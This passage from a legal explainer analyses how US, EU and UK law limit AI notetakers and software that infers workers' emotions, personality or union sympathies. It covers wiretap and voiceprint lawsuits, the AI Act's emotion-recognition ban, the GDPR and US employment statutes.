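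California's federal courts have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is a third party to its customer's conversations. Under the extension test, the vendor is not a third party if it only provides a service to that customer. Under the capability test, it is a third party if it could use the data for its own purposes. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc*, which concerned an AI system that took phone orders for Domino's, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the capability test and let the case continue. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that the court relied partly on ConverseNow's website, which advertised a "self-learning system" that processed millions of conversations a month.

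In another case, *Valencia v. Invoca*, the plaintiff alleged undisclosed phrase-spotting, conversation analysis and sentiment detection by a third party, the kind of analysis that goes into a profile. Holland & Knight (2026) report that these allegations were enough to plead eavesdropping. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a similar argument in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, which concerns a call to a restaurant. The plaintiff heard that the call would be recorded, but says this did not tell her that an AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes.

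Defendants have won some of these cases. Inside Class Actions reports that in January 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a federal claim about AI analysis of calls to a dentist's office, because the analysis fell within the law's exception for the ordinary course of business. In July, a California court dismissed a case about Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Bleicher and Landis explain that the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed, and could have switched the features off. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. The argument about switching the features off might be weaker against a worker whose administrator controls that setting.

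This helps workers less than it might seem to. The case against the vendors rests mainly on the allegation that they use conversations for their own benefit, but a worker may have more to fear from the employer. A vendor that doesn't train on the conversations but passes every mood score to the worker's manager would have a stronger argument that it is only a tool.

### Fireflies and the Illinois voiceprint law

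The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects voiceprints but not ordinary recordings. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data.

In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), Katelin Cruz says the notetaker Fireflies did none of this. In November 2025 she attended a nonprofit group's online meeting where the host had enabled Fireflies, and she sued a month later. She had no account, had not accepted the company's terms and had signed nothing. Her argument depends on a feature that recognises speakers, which she says creates and stores a voiceprint of everyone present. Another case against Fireflies is pending in California. When Barnes & Thornburg reviewed the notetaker cases on 12 August 2026, no court had ruled on the merits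 of any of them.

Companies often dispute whether they have made a voiceprint. Meta argued that BIPA did not apply to the voice recordings it held from Facebook and Messenger, and that it had never used them to identify the plaintiff. In June 2026, a judge refused to end that case because the two sides disagreed about whether Meta's systems could identify people by their voices (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*). Meta won a California voiceprint case in September after a judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Authorisation is a much less useful defence against someone like Cruz, who never had an account.

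BIPA would protect some workers from profiling and not others, for reasons that have little to do with privacy. If six people join a meeting from one conference room, the law may require a written release from each of them, because software needs their voiceprints to tell who is speaking. If the same six join from their own accounts, the accounts identify them, and the software can build the same profiles without a release. The voiceprint rule also wouldn't cover profiles built from chat, which involve no voice data.

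The release is also a weak form of consent at work. In employment, the statute defines it to include "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment", so an Illinois employer can tell staff to sign or leave. The signature shows that they had notice, but European regulators would not regard the consent as freely given.

### Granola and the invisible notetaker

Otter and Fireflies appear in a meeting's list of participants, but Granola captures sound from its user's own computer, so nothing joins the call. Its website has advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." On 30 July 2026, a Florida woman sued Granola in California (*Chamberlain v. Granola*), alleging that it had transcribed her meetings without her knowledge. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) emphasise in *The Wave Continues to Build* that she had never used the product or agreed to its terms.

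Granola says it does not save audio. It offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert other participants, but both are off by default, and the company tells customers that they are responsible for any notice or consent the law requires. On some plans, it also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out. The other people in the meeting can't opt out and probably don't know the data is used this way.

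The Granola case is stronger on notice than the one against Otter, because nobody can consent, even silently, to software they don't know about. The federal claim may still fail, since the Granola user consented. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the regional appeals court requires a criminal or tortious purpose separate from the interception itself, while the wrongs alleged here are essentially the recording. Their argument now looks less certain, because a day after they wrote it, Lee accepted a similar theory against Otter as plausible. If the federal claim fails, the plaintiff, who lives in Florida, will have to rely on California law, which would make it harder to represent people across the country. Bleicher and Landis reported no ruling in the case as of 22 October.

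### Agreeing collectively

If one worker can't safely refuse profiling and can't speak for her colleagues, a union or works council (a body that staff elect to represent them) may be able to refuse on everyone's behalf without singling anyone out. It can also negotiate over things an individual never sees, such as the scoring criteria hidden from the British call-centre workers.

German works councils have the most power to limit profiling. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, councils have also had a right to outside expertise when they assess AI. A council could accept transcripts but refuse mood scores, or insist that the company delete profiles after 30 days.

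Under the GDPR, only the individual can consent to the processing of their data, so a collective agreement doesn't count as consent. In December 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a German company that had moved staff data to a new HR system under an agreement with its works council. The court held that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including the rule that processing must be necessary, and that judges can fully review whether they do, so a works council can't approve profiling that would otherwise be unlawful.

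Majority support doesn't necessarily protect the people with the most to lose either. If 90 of 100 employees would accept mood analysis in return for a 2% pay rise, a union might reasonably take the deal. The ten who object could include someone hiding a depressive illness. For that person 2% is poor compensation, but they can't explain why at a union meeting without revealing the illness.

Collective agreements also don't cover software that staff bring in themselves. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT, partly because the employees used it through private accounts that the employer could not see. A notetaking app on a colleague's personal account could pose the same problem, and it would also record other people. Many workers have nobody to negotiate for them. In the United States, only about 6% of private-sector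 employees belong to a union, and a union would not normally represent the job applicants, freelancers and customers on the same calls.

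## What does European Union law prohibit and permit?

Three European Union laws set most of the limits on profiling that apply whatever a worker has agreed to and whether or not she has a union. The AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions from their voices, faces or other bodily signals, and from December 2027 it will impose duties on companies that sell or use other AI for managing staff. The GDPR covers all processing of personal data, including the text of messages. A directive on platform work is the strictest of the three, but it protects only people who get work through a platform, such as a food delivery app.

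An employer that uses software to detect anger in a worker's voice during a meeting is very probably breaking the AI Act, but the Act's ban doesn't apply to detecting the same anger in her chat messages. Whether that is legal depends on how a regulator would apply the GDPR.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban. Civil society groups and data protection authorities called for it, and the European Parliament added it in 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

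The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

- Somebody sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it. The ban therefore binds both vendors and employers.
- The system identifies or infers emotions.
- It does so in a workplace or an educational institution. A workplace can be an office, a car or a video call, and the ban also protects freelancers, volunteers and job applicants.
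- No medical or safety reason justifies it.

The Commission then adds that the system must infer the emotion from biometric data, a requirement that is not in Article 5(1)(f) itself. It takes this from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" and argues that the rules on inferring emotions should all have a similar scope. Biometric data here includes faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and typing rhythm.

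The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by claiming to detect an angry "attitude". But the ban doesn't cover pain and fatigue, which count as physical states, and software may record a smile or a raised voice as long as it doesn't infer feelings from them. Software could legally report that Ana spoke more loudly than usual but not that she was angry, though her manager will probably infer anger from the report. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers could exploit this distinction by describing a product as detecting expressions when it infers emotions.

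The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. Medical uses must involve certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer could measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not use the readings to judge their performance.

The Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition to train its staff, provided that HR never sees the results and they can't affect anyone's appraisal or promotion. This seems sensible, and the arrangement resembles the private coaching tool that could pass the test for free consent. But the ban's text has no exception for training, and a court might not accept one.

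The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). The higher figure applies to large companies, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

### Six cases

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the ban means. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. In this table, "clear" means that the answer follows directly from the guidelines.

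| What the software does | Does the ban apply? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Infers mood from tone of voice in a meeting | Yes | Clear |
| Infers anxiety from typing rhythm | Yes | Clear, but it depends on a disputed definition of biometric data |
| Infers anger from the words of a chat message | No | Fairly clear |
| Detects burnout | Yes from a voice or face, no from text | Clear for voices and faces, fairly clear for text |
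| Infers personality from a transcript | No | Fairly clear |
| Infers customers' emotions in a call centre, but also hears staff | Not for customers, but yes for staff | The rule is clear, but how to comply is not |

**Tone of voice.** The Commission gives the example of software that monitors the emotional tone of hybrid teams through the voices and images in their video calls, which the ban covers even if the aim is to prevent conflict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban also covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings and infers emotions as a secondary function. An employer that switches that function on is using AI to infer emotions, so it would be hard to argue that the ban doesn't apply to the employer. Whether it applies to the vendor is less certain, though a footnote in the Commission's guidelines suggests that selling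 a system capable of inferring emotions may be enough.

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers typing rhythm only if it counts as biometric data. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they make it possible to identify someone uniquely or confirm who they are. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, and the Commission applies this broader definition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, according to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law). If a court agreed, software could legally infer anxiety from typing that isn't distinctive enough to identify anyone. The same argument could weaken the ban for voices.

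**Chat messages.** The Commission's example is software that analyses text to define the tone of an article. Scoring the writer's mood is quite different, but the Commission's reason, that text is not biometric data, applies to both.

A transcript is harder to classify because it is made from speech. A system that receives only the words is probably outside the ban. One could argue that the words come from the technical processing of biometric data, but that reading would make every dictated email biometric too. A system that also uses pitch or loudness is inside the ban. Some newer models process audio directly, so an employer may not know whether the system it has bought uses only the words.

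The Commission says that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work does not qualify for the medical exception, and neither does general monitoring of stress. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so the ban may not cover software that detects tiredness from a person's voice. A slow, flat voice could mean that someone is tired, sad or burnt out, so vendors have an incentive to say that their software detects tiredness.

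**Personality.** A trait such as extraversion isn't an emotion, so the ban on inferring emotions probably wouldn't cover a personality score, even one based on a voice. Neuroticism could be an exception, because software that estimated it by detecting worry in someone's voice over many meetings would be inferring emotions in the process.

Lawyers disagree more about intentions, such as a plan to resign. The Act mentions intentions in its definition of emotion recognition but not in the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore doubts that the ban covers them, while the law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as saying it does. The Dutch data protection authority also thinks the ban covers intentions. The dispute matters only for software that uses biometric data. On either view, the ban does not apply to an employer that predicts resignations from emails.

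A call centre may analyse customers' voices, for example to help staff cope with angry callers, but it must not track its employees' emotions. If the caller and the worker are recorded on separate tracks, the software can ignore the worker's track. If they share one track, the software must first identify who is speaking, and each mistake could produce an emotion score for a worker. The Commission asks for safeguards but does not say how often the software may misidentify the speaker.

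An employer can use software to profile workers without scoring their voices, for example by ranking them on how angry their customers sound. The ban would not prevent this, because the employer would be evaluating the workers' performance without inferring the workers' emotions.

### Should the ban cover words?

The legislators' stated reasons mostly concern bodily expression. One recital says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, that software is unreliable at identifying emotions, and that systems using biometric data are intrusive. A defender of the limit could add that people choose their words more deliberately than their tone of voice and have little control over their heartbeat.

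There is also a practical reason to leave text out of the ban. Any good language model can detect anger in an email. A ban on selling employers any system with that ability would cover almost every chatbot, including one that helps someone soften a draft before sending it.

But most of the reasons for banning emotion recognition also apply to words. Software has serious trouble identifying the emotions writers say they felt, so if unreliability justifies a ban on inferring emotions from voices, it also counts against inferring them from messages. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work, which is the same in a chat as in a meeting. Words can also be more revealing than tone, since a message such as "I can't do another weekend like that" gives away more than a sigh.

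The limit also makes the ban easy to avoid. An employer barred from analysing the sound of a meeting can transcribe the recording, delete the audio and ask a language model how each person seemed to feel.

Lawmakers could meet the practical objection by banning employers from scoring the emotions of identifiable workers, whatever data they use, without restricting chatbots and writing aids. Employers could mostly keep using tools that detect bullying, because software can recognise a threat without inferring how its author felt. On balance, limiting the ban to biometric data is hard to justify for individual mood scores.

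The case for extending the ban to personality is weaker. Employers may legally give staff personality questionnaires, and it would be odd to ban only one way of measuring the same trait. There are still good reasons to treat inference differently, since people who fill in a questionnaire know they are being assessed and can choose their answers. A personality label could also do more lasting damage than a mood score, because people expect traits such as neuroticism to last longer than moods.

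### The high-risk rules

Profiles that fall outside the ban may still count as high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, high-risk uses at work include recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. These uses cover most of the profiles employers would want to make of individuals, such as scores for customer calls or personality profiles used to staff projects. They might not cover a report on the mood of a whole department.

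Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an employer can't avoid these rules by having a manager approve each result, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Software that only transcribes a meeting would therefore be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it also scored each speaker's contribution. Moving the scoring to a separate program would not restore the exemption, because the Commission would assess the two programs as one system.

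The Commission published these guidelines as a draft in May 2026, and there is no formal timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

A bigger weakness is that the classification depends on the vendor's intended use for the system. The maker of a general chatbot doesn't usually intend it to rank employees, but a manager can paste in a month of messages and ask for a ranking. The Act deals with this by treating a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its provider, with all the duties of a vendor. Microsoft, for example, says it did not design People Skills for decisions about promotion. An employer that used it that way could become responsible for proving it meets the high-risk requirements. Few managers who paste messages into a chatbot are likely to know about this rule.

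Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions, keep the system's logs and appoint someone competent to oversee it.

Article 26(7) will also require employers to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. It does not require employers to obtain their agreement or to show each worker the software's inferences about them.

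The Act requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and the vendor to state what it is, but it sets no minimum. A personality score that correlates with self-report at only 0.2 might therefore be legal if the vendor disclosed the figure. Disclosure could still help, since an employer that sees the figure may decide not to buy the system.

A new rule makes it easier to find out which workers a system misjudges. To compare error rates for disabled and non-disabled staff, for example, an employer needs to know who is disabled, but data protection law tightly restricts that information. Since July 2026, employers that use high-risk systems have been allowed, but not required, to process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards.

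### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that vendors would use to show compliance were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

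| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people when a permitted system analyses their emotions |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for recruitment and managing workers, including the duty to inform workers |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

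Employers must already obey the ban on emotion recognition, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Since August, a call centre that analyses its customers' emotions has had to tell them so. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect these transparency duties (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption also covers later copies of the same product. If a vendor first sells a call-scoring tool in November 2027, an employer could install the unchanged tool in 2029 and apparently not have to notify its workers under the Act.

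This exemption gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them, even if a redesign would make them more accurate. Its effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Vendors often replace the underlying language model, and it is unclear whether that would count. The ban on inferring emotions at work has no such exemption, so it also covers older systems.

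### What the GDPR adds

Some protections for workers won't apply until 2027, but the GDPR already requires employers to tell people what personal data they process and why. It covers chat messages and personality scores as fully as voice data. Its weakness is that it bans few practices outright, so whether profiling is lawful usually depends on the employer's reasons and safeguards.

#### Decisions based on a score

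Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to an outright ban. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer could try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager make the final decision.

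In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for explaining the score.

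By the same reasoning, a vendor's score for a worker could count as a decision if managers nearly always follow it. A company that dismisses 49 of the 50 people its software ranks lowest will struggle to show that its managers made up their own minds. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much. In the SCHUFA case, one company calculated the score and another used it, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when an employer does both.

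Article 22 also does little about representational harm. If a profile calls someone "defensive" and colleagues start avoiding them, there may be no decision for that person to challenge.

#### Inferring sensitive information

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, union membership, religion and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this protection to inferences. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it ruled that an order for medicine from a pharmacy is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine.

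Software that infers a worker's pregnancy from moved meetings and a cancelled trip would be producing health data. This would probably be true even if the inference were wrong, because the EU's Court of Justice said in a 2023 case involving Meta that the protection does not depend on whether the information is correct. A burnout score probably counts too, since health data include information about mental health, but a note that someone sounded irritable on Tuesday probably doesn't.

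This reasoning needs a limit. A good enough model could infer something about a person's health from almost any email archive. If that made the whole archive sensitive, companies could hardly keep email. Courts will probably have to consider what an employer tries to infer, as well as what it could infer.

#### Seeing and correcting a profile

Workers can ask for a copy of their personal data, including conclusions about them. In a 2017 case about an Irish trainee accountant, Peter Nowak, the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on his exam paper were his personal data. A manager's notes about a worker or a model's personality scores are similar to those comments. In February 2025, the court ruled that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to an understandable explanation of how it was reached, and that a complex formula is not enough.

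Correcting a profile is harder than seeing it. If a transcript attributes a colleague's insult to a worker, she can ask her employer to fix it and point to the recording. But if a model labels her "defensive", she has to dispute an opinion. She could argue that the evidence behind it is wrong or incomplete, or ask to add a statement of her own. The court also said in Nowak that a candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam.

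#### Has reform changed this?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, leaves these rights intact. It does not include two changes to the GDPR that the Commission proposed separately in November 2025. One would allow companies to automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. The other would let them refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That could hurt workers, who often request their data to prepare for a dispute with their employer.

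### The Budapest Bank decision

The GDPR can restrict emotion analysis even without the AI Act, as a Hungarian case shows. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls for signs of dissatisfaction, based partly on the speakers' emotions. The results helped the bank decide which customers to call back. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €0.7 million) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

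The bank had relied on its legitimate interests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority said the bank needed to weigh these separately against its employees' interests and its customers' interests, because employees are in a subordinate position. The bank therefore had to justify the tool's effects on staff, even though the tool was aimed at customers.

The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data whose analysis posed a high risk, rather than as biometric data. The same reasoning could apply to a mood score based on chat messages, which makes the decision more useful to workers whose employers analyse text.

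Relying on this decision would be risky, however, because one national authority's decision does not bind the others, and another employer might present better safeguards or a stronger reason. The AI Act's ban makes it unnecessary to weigh safeguards and reasons for voices, but that weighing remains the main protection for text.

### Stricter rules for platform workers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bans some kinds of profiling on digital labour platforms without asking whether the data are biometric. Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

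- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state,
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives,
- collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work,
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action,
- infer sensitive characteristics, including health, disability, religion and union membership,
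- identify a worker by comparing their biometric data with a database.

Suppose a courier writes to a colleague, "This app is driving me mad, shall we all log off on Friday?" An ordinary employer could score the message for anger without breaching the AI Act's ban, because the message is text. A platform that did the same would violate Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive, which prohibits processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Article 7 also prohibits using the message to predict a strike.

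Article 7 has no exception for consent, medical reasons or safety. It also protects self-employed people and applies from the start of recruitment. But it may not cover personality, because traits such as extraversion are lasting and the article refers to a psychological "state". It applies only to automated systems, so it would not stop a manager from reading messages and forming an opinion.

The directive also requires platforms to tell workers' representatives, before using a monitoring system, what data it collects, why, and who receives the data. Platforms must seek workers' views when assessing the risks to their privacy, and give the assessment to their representatives. Platforms that break the data rules can be fined up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

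EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier whose country missed the deadline may have to rely on the GDPR until parliament acts.

The bigger limitation of the Platform Work Directive is that it covers only companies that organise work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to do so. A bank's call centre would not normally qualify. A platform courier therefore has stronger protection for what she says at work than a call-centre worker, whose job consists mostly of talking.

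In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would extend similar limits to all workers, including a ban on processing data about their emotional state. The Commission does not have to do so. Member countries can act sooner, because the AI Act lets them give workers stronger protection against AI that employers use, and let unions and employers agree on such protection. A country could therefore ban mood scores based on chat messages.

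## How do the United States and the United Kingdom regulate it?

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, and no federal law specifically restricts software that infers workers' emotions or personality. Profiling staff can still violate older laws on discrimination, medical tests, lie detectors and union organising, and a few states have added rules on automated decisions. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but never adopted the AI Act, and it has since loosened its rules on automated decisions.

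Suppose a US company uses a language model to profile Maria from three months of her chats and meeting transcripts. The profile includes a high neuroticism score, a flag for possible depression, a label of "evasive" on some of her replies to her manager and a prediction that she would support a union. A different law applies to each of the four inferences.

### Discrimination: the neuroticism score

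Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one of these groups without the employer intending it. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in a 1971 case about a power company that made workers pass general aptitude tests to move into better jobs.

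A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice disadvantages a group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Women score somewhat higher than men on neuroticism questionnaires on average, so a company that promotes people with low scores may promote fewer women. Maria would have difficulty with the first step because she needs promotion rates for men and women, which the company holds. The plaintiffs suing Meta over its layoffs had the same difficulty. The company would struggle at the second step, because there is little evidence that personality scores drawn from ordinary messages predict job performance. If the software has misjudged Maria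 for reasons unrelated to her sex or another protected characteristic, she has no claim under Title VII.

She also can't count on much help from the government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, then told its staff to close most pending disparate-impact complaints. It filed 94 lawsuits of all types in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 217 in 2018 (Maatman, Karasik and colleagues, 2025, *Signaling A Slowdown?*). The order did not change Title VII, so workers can still sue, but they have to find their own lawyers and statisticians.

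### Disability: the depression flag

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans medical examinations before a job offer. Once someone has the job, the employer can require one only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Whether the ADA restricts Maria's profile therefore depends largely on whether it counts as a medical examination.

The closest precedent is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, made staff who wanted promotion take a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. One statement was "My soul sometimes leaves my body." Anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests lost the chance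 of promotion. Three brothers who worked there sued.

Rent-A-Center argued that it was measuring personality and mood, and that someone might score high on depression because he had lost his keys that morning. The judges asked why a company would want to deny somebody a promotion for feeling sad on the day of the test. They held that the MMPI was a medical examination because its designers meant it at least partly to reveal mental illness and its use hurt the prospects of people with mental disabilities. They reached this conclusion even though no psychologist had interpreted the results and the company said it used a scoring method intended for employment.

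The depression flag in Maria's profile resembles the MMPI because the software looks for signs of a mental illness. A vendor that called the flag a "wellbeing indicator" would be making much the same argument that failed for Rent-A-Center. The neuroticism score is probably not a medical examination, because EEOC guidance excludes tests of personality traits. Someone with an anxiety disorder would probably score high on neuroticism, and the court gave weight to such effects, but it also relied on the test's design.

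Maria might still lose for two reasons. First, she never took a test. The EEOC defines a medical examination as a "procedure or test that seeks information" about someone's impairments or health. A search of her messages is arguably a procedure, but this would extend a rule that courts have applied to tests people knew they were taking. Second, she already has the job. In *Karraker*, both sides agreed to treat promotion candidates like job applicants, and the company did not argue business necessity. An employer that monitors current staff probably would. The outcome may also depend on where she works. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split between two appeals courts, the Seventh and Eighth Circuits, over tests based on the MMPI.

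The brothers lost a separate privacy claim because they could not show that anyone had disclosed their results, which the company kept in personnel files. Illinois law also allows disclosure to people with a "natural and proper interest" in the information. Maria's manager would presumably qualify, so this kind of claim gives her little protection against a profile that changes how people at the company see her.

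### Lie detectors: the word "evasive"

Since 1988, US federal law has banned most private employers from using lie detectors to select staff (The Boston Globe, 2023). Massachusetts has a broader law, which covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used for "purporting to assist in" detecting deception or judging a person's honesty. This includes software, whether or not it works and whether it analyses a voice or a chat message. Both applicants and current employees can sue for triple their lost wages.

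Brendan Baker, the plaintiff in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2024), applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS and took a video interview run by the company HireVue. The questions included "What does integrity mean to you?" According to his complaint, AI then analysed his facial expressions, eye contact and voice, and CVS received an "employability score". HireVue had advertised that it could help with "lie detection" and "screening out embellishers".

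The judge refused to dismiss the claim that CVS's application form lacked a warning the statute requires. CVS had asked her to dismiss only that claim, so she did not decide whether HireVue's analysis of faces and voices was a lie detector test. The case settled that July, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). HireVue says it has dropped that analysis, but software still scores the transcribed answers.

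Later cases have depended on why the employer used the tool. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed a similar claim against the bank JPMorgan because the applicant had shown that HireVue interviews could detect deception, but not that the bank used them for that purpose (Fisher Phillips, *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*). At a hearing in July 2026, appeal judges also appeared to doubt that the bank's tool was a lie detector (Cullen, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*).

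Two decisions from February 2026 suggest when a job assessment might count as a lie detector. One judge rejected the argument that AT&T's assessment was a lie detector because it told applicants to answer honestly (Manganis, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*, 2026). Another judge let a case against Amazon continue. According to that complaint, Amazon said it used its assessment to spot "suspicious behavior" such as fabrications (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims*, 2026).

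On this reasoning, a Massachusetts manager who asks a model whether Maria is lying has probably broken the law. If the manager asks for a general profile and the model's output describes her as evasive, the employer can say that it was not trying to detect lies. Fisher Phillips advises employers to avoid vendors that advertise "honesty scoring" and to ask their existing vendors to change their wording, which could leave the software unchanged.

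### Labour law: the union prediction

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers who organise or complain together about pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give workers the impression that it is being spied on. If Maria's company fired her because the software predicted that she would support a union, it would break the law even if the prediction was wrong.

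The law is less clear about making and storing the prediction. An employer that searches messages for union supporters is probably carrying out illegal surveillance. But employers can generally monitor their own systems for ordinary business reasons, and can usually bar staff from using work email to organise. A language model makes these rules hard to apply, because a manager who asks it about "risks to the project" could receive a list of people who are angry about pay.

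In 2022, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, proposed that monitoring be presumed illegal if, taken as a whole, it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The act doesn't cover supervisors, independent contractors or farm workers, and the Board can order back pay but can't fine an employer. The EU's directive on platform work is much simpler on this point because it bans predicting whether workers will organise.

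### State rules on automated decisions

Illinois, Colorado and California have rules that deal with automated decisions directly. This table gives their status in December 2026.

| Rules | Who must comply | Notice | Assessment | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Nearly all employers in the state | Yes | None | No special process, but workers can sue | In force since January 2026 |
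| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employers doing business in the state | Before use and after a bad outcome | None | Human review, within limits | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California civil-rights regulations | Employers with at least five staff | None | Optional, but bias testing can help a defence | No special process, but workers can sue | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy regulations | Larger for-profit businesses | Before use | Risk assessment | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Decision rules start 1 January 2027 |

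#### Illinois

HB 3773 bans uses of AI that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. This gives Illinois workers a state version of the disparate-impact rule that the federal government has stopped prioritising. They can enforce it by filing a charge or suing, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. The law would probably cover Maria's profile if the profile influenced such a decision, because the law's definition of AI includes any system that "infers" how to generate predictions or recommendations from its input (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*).

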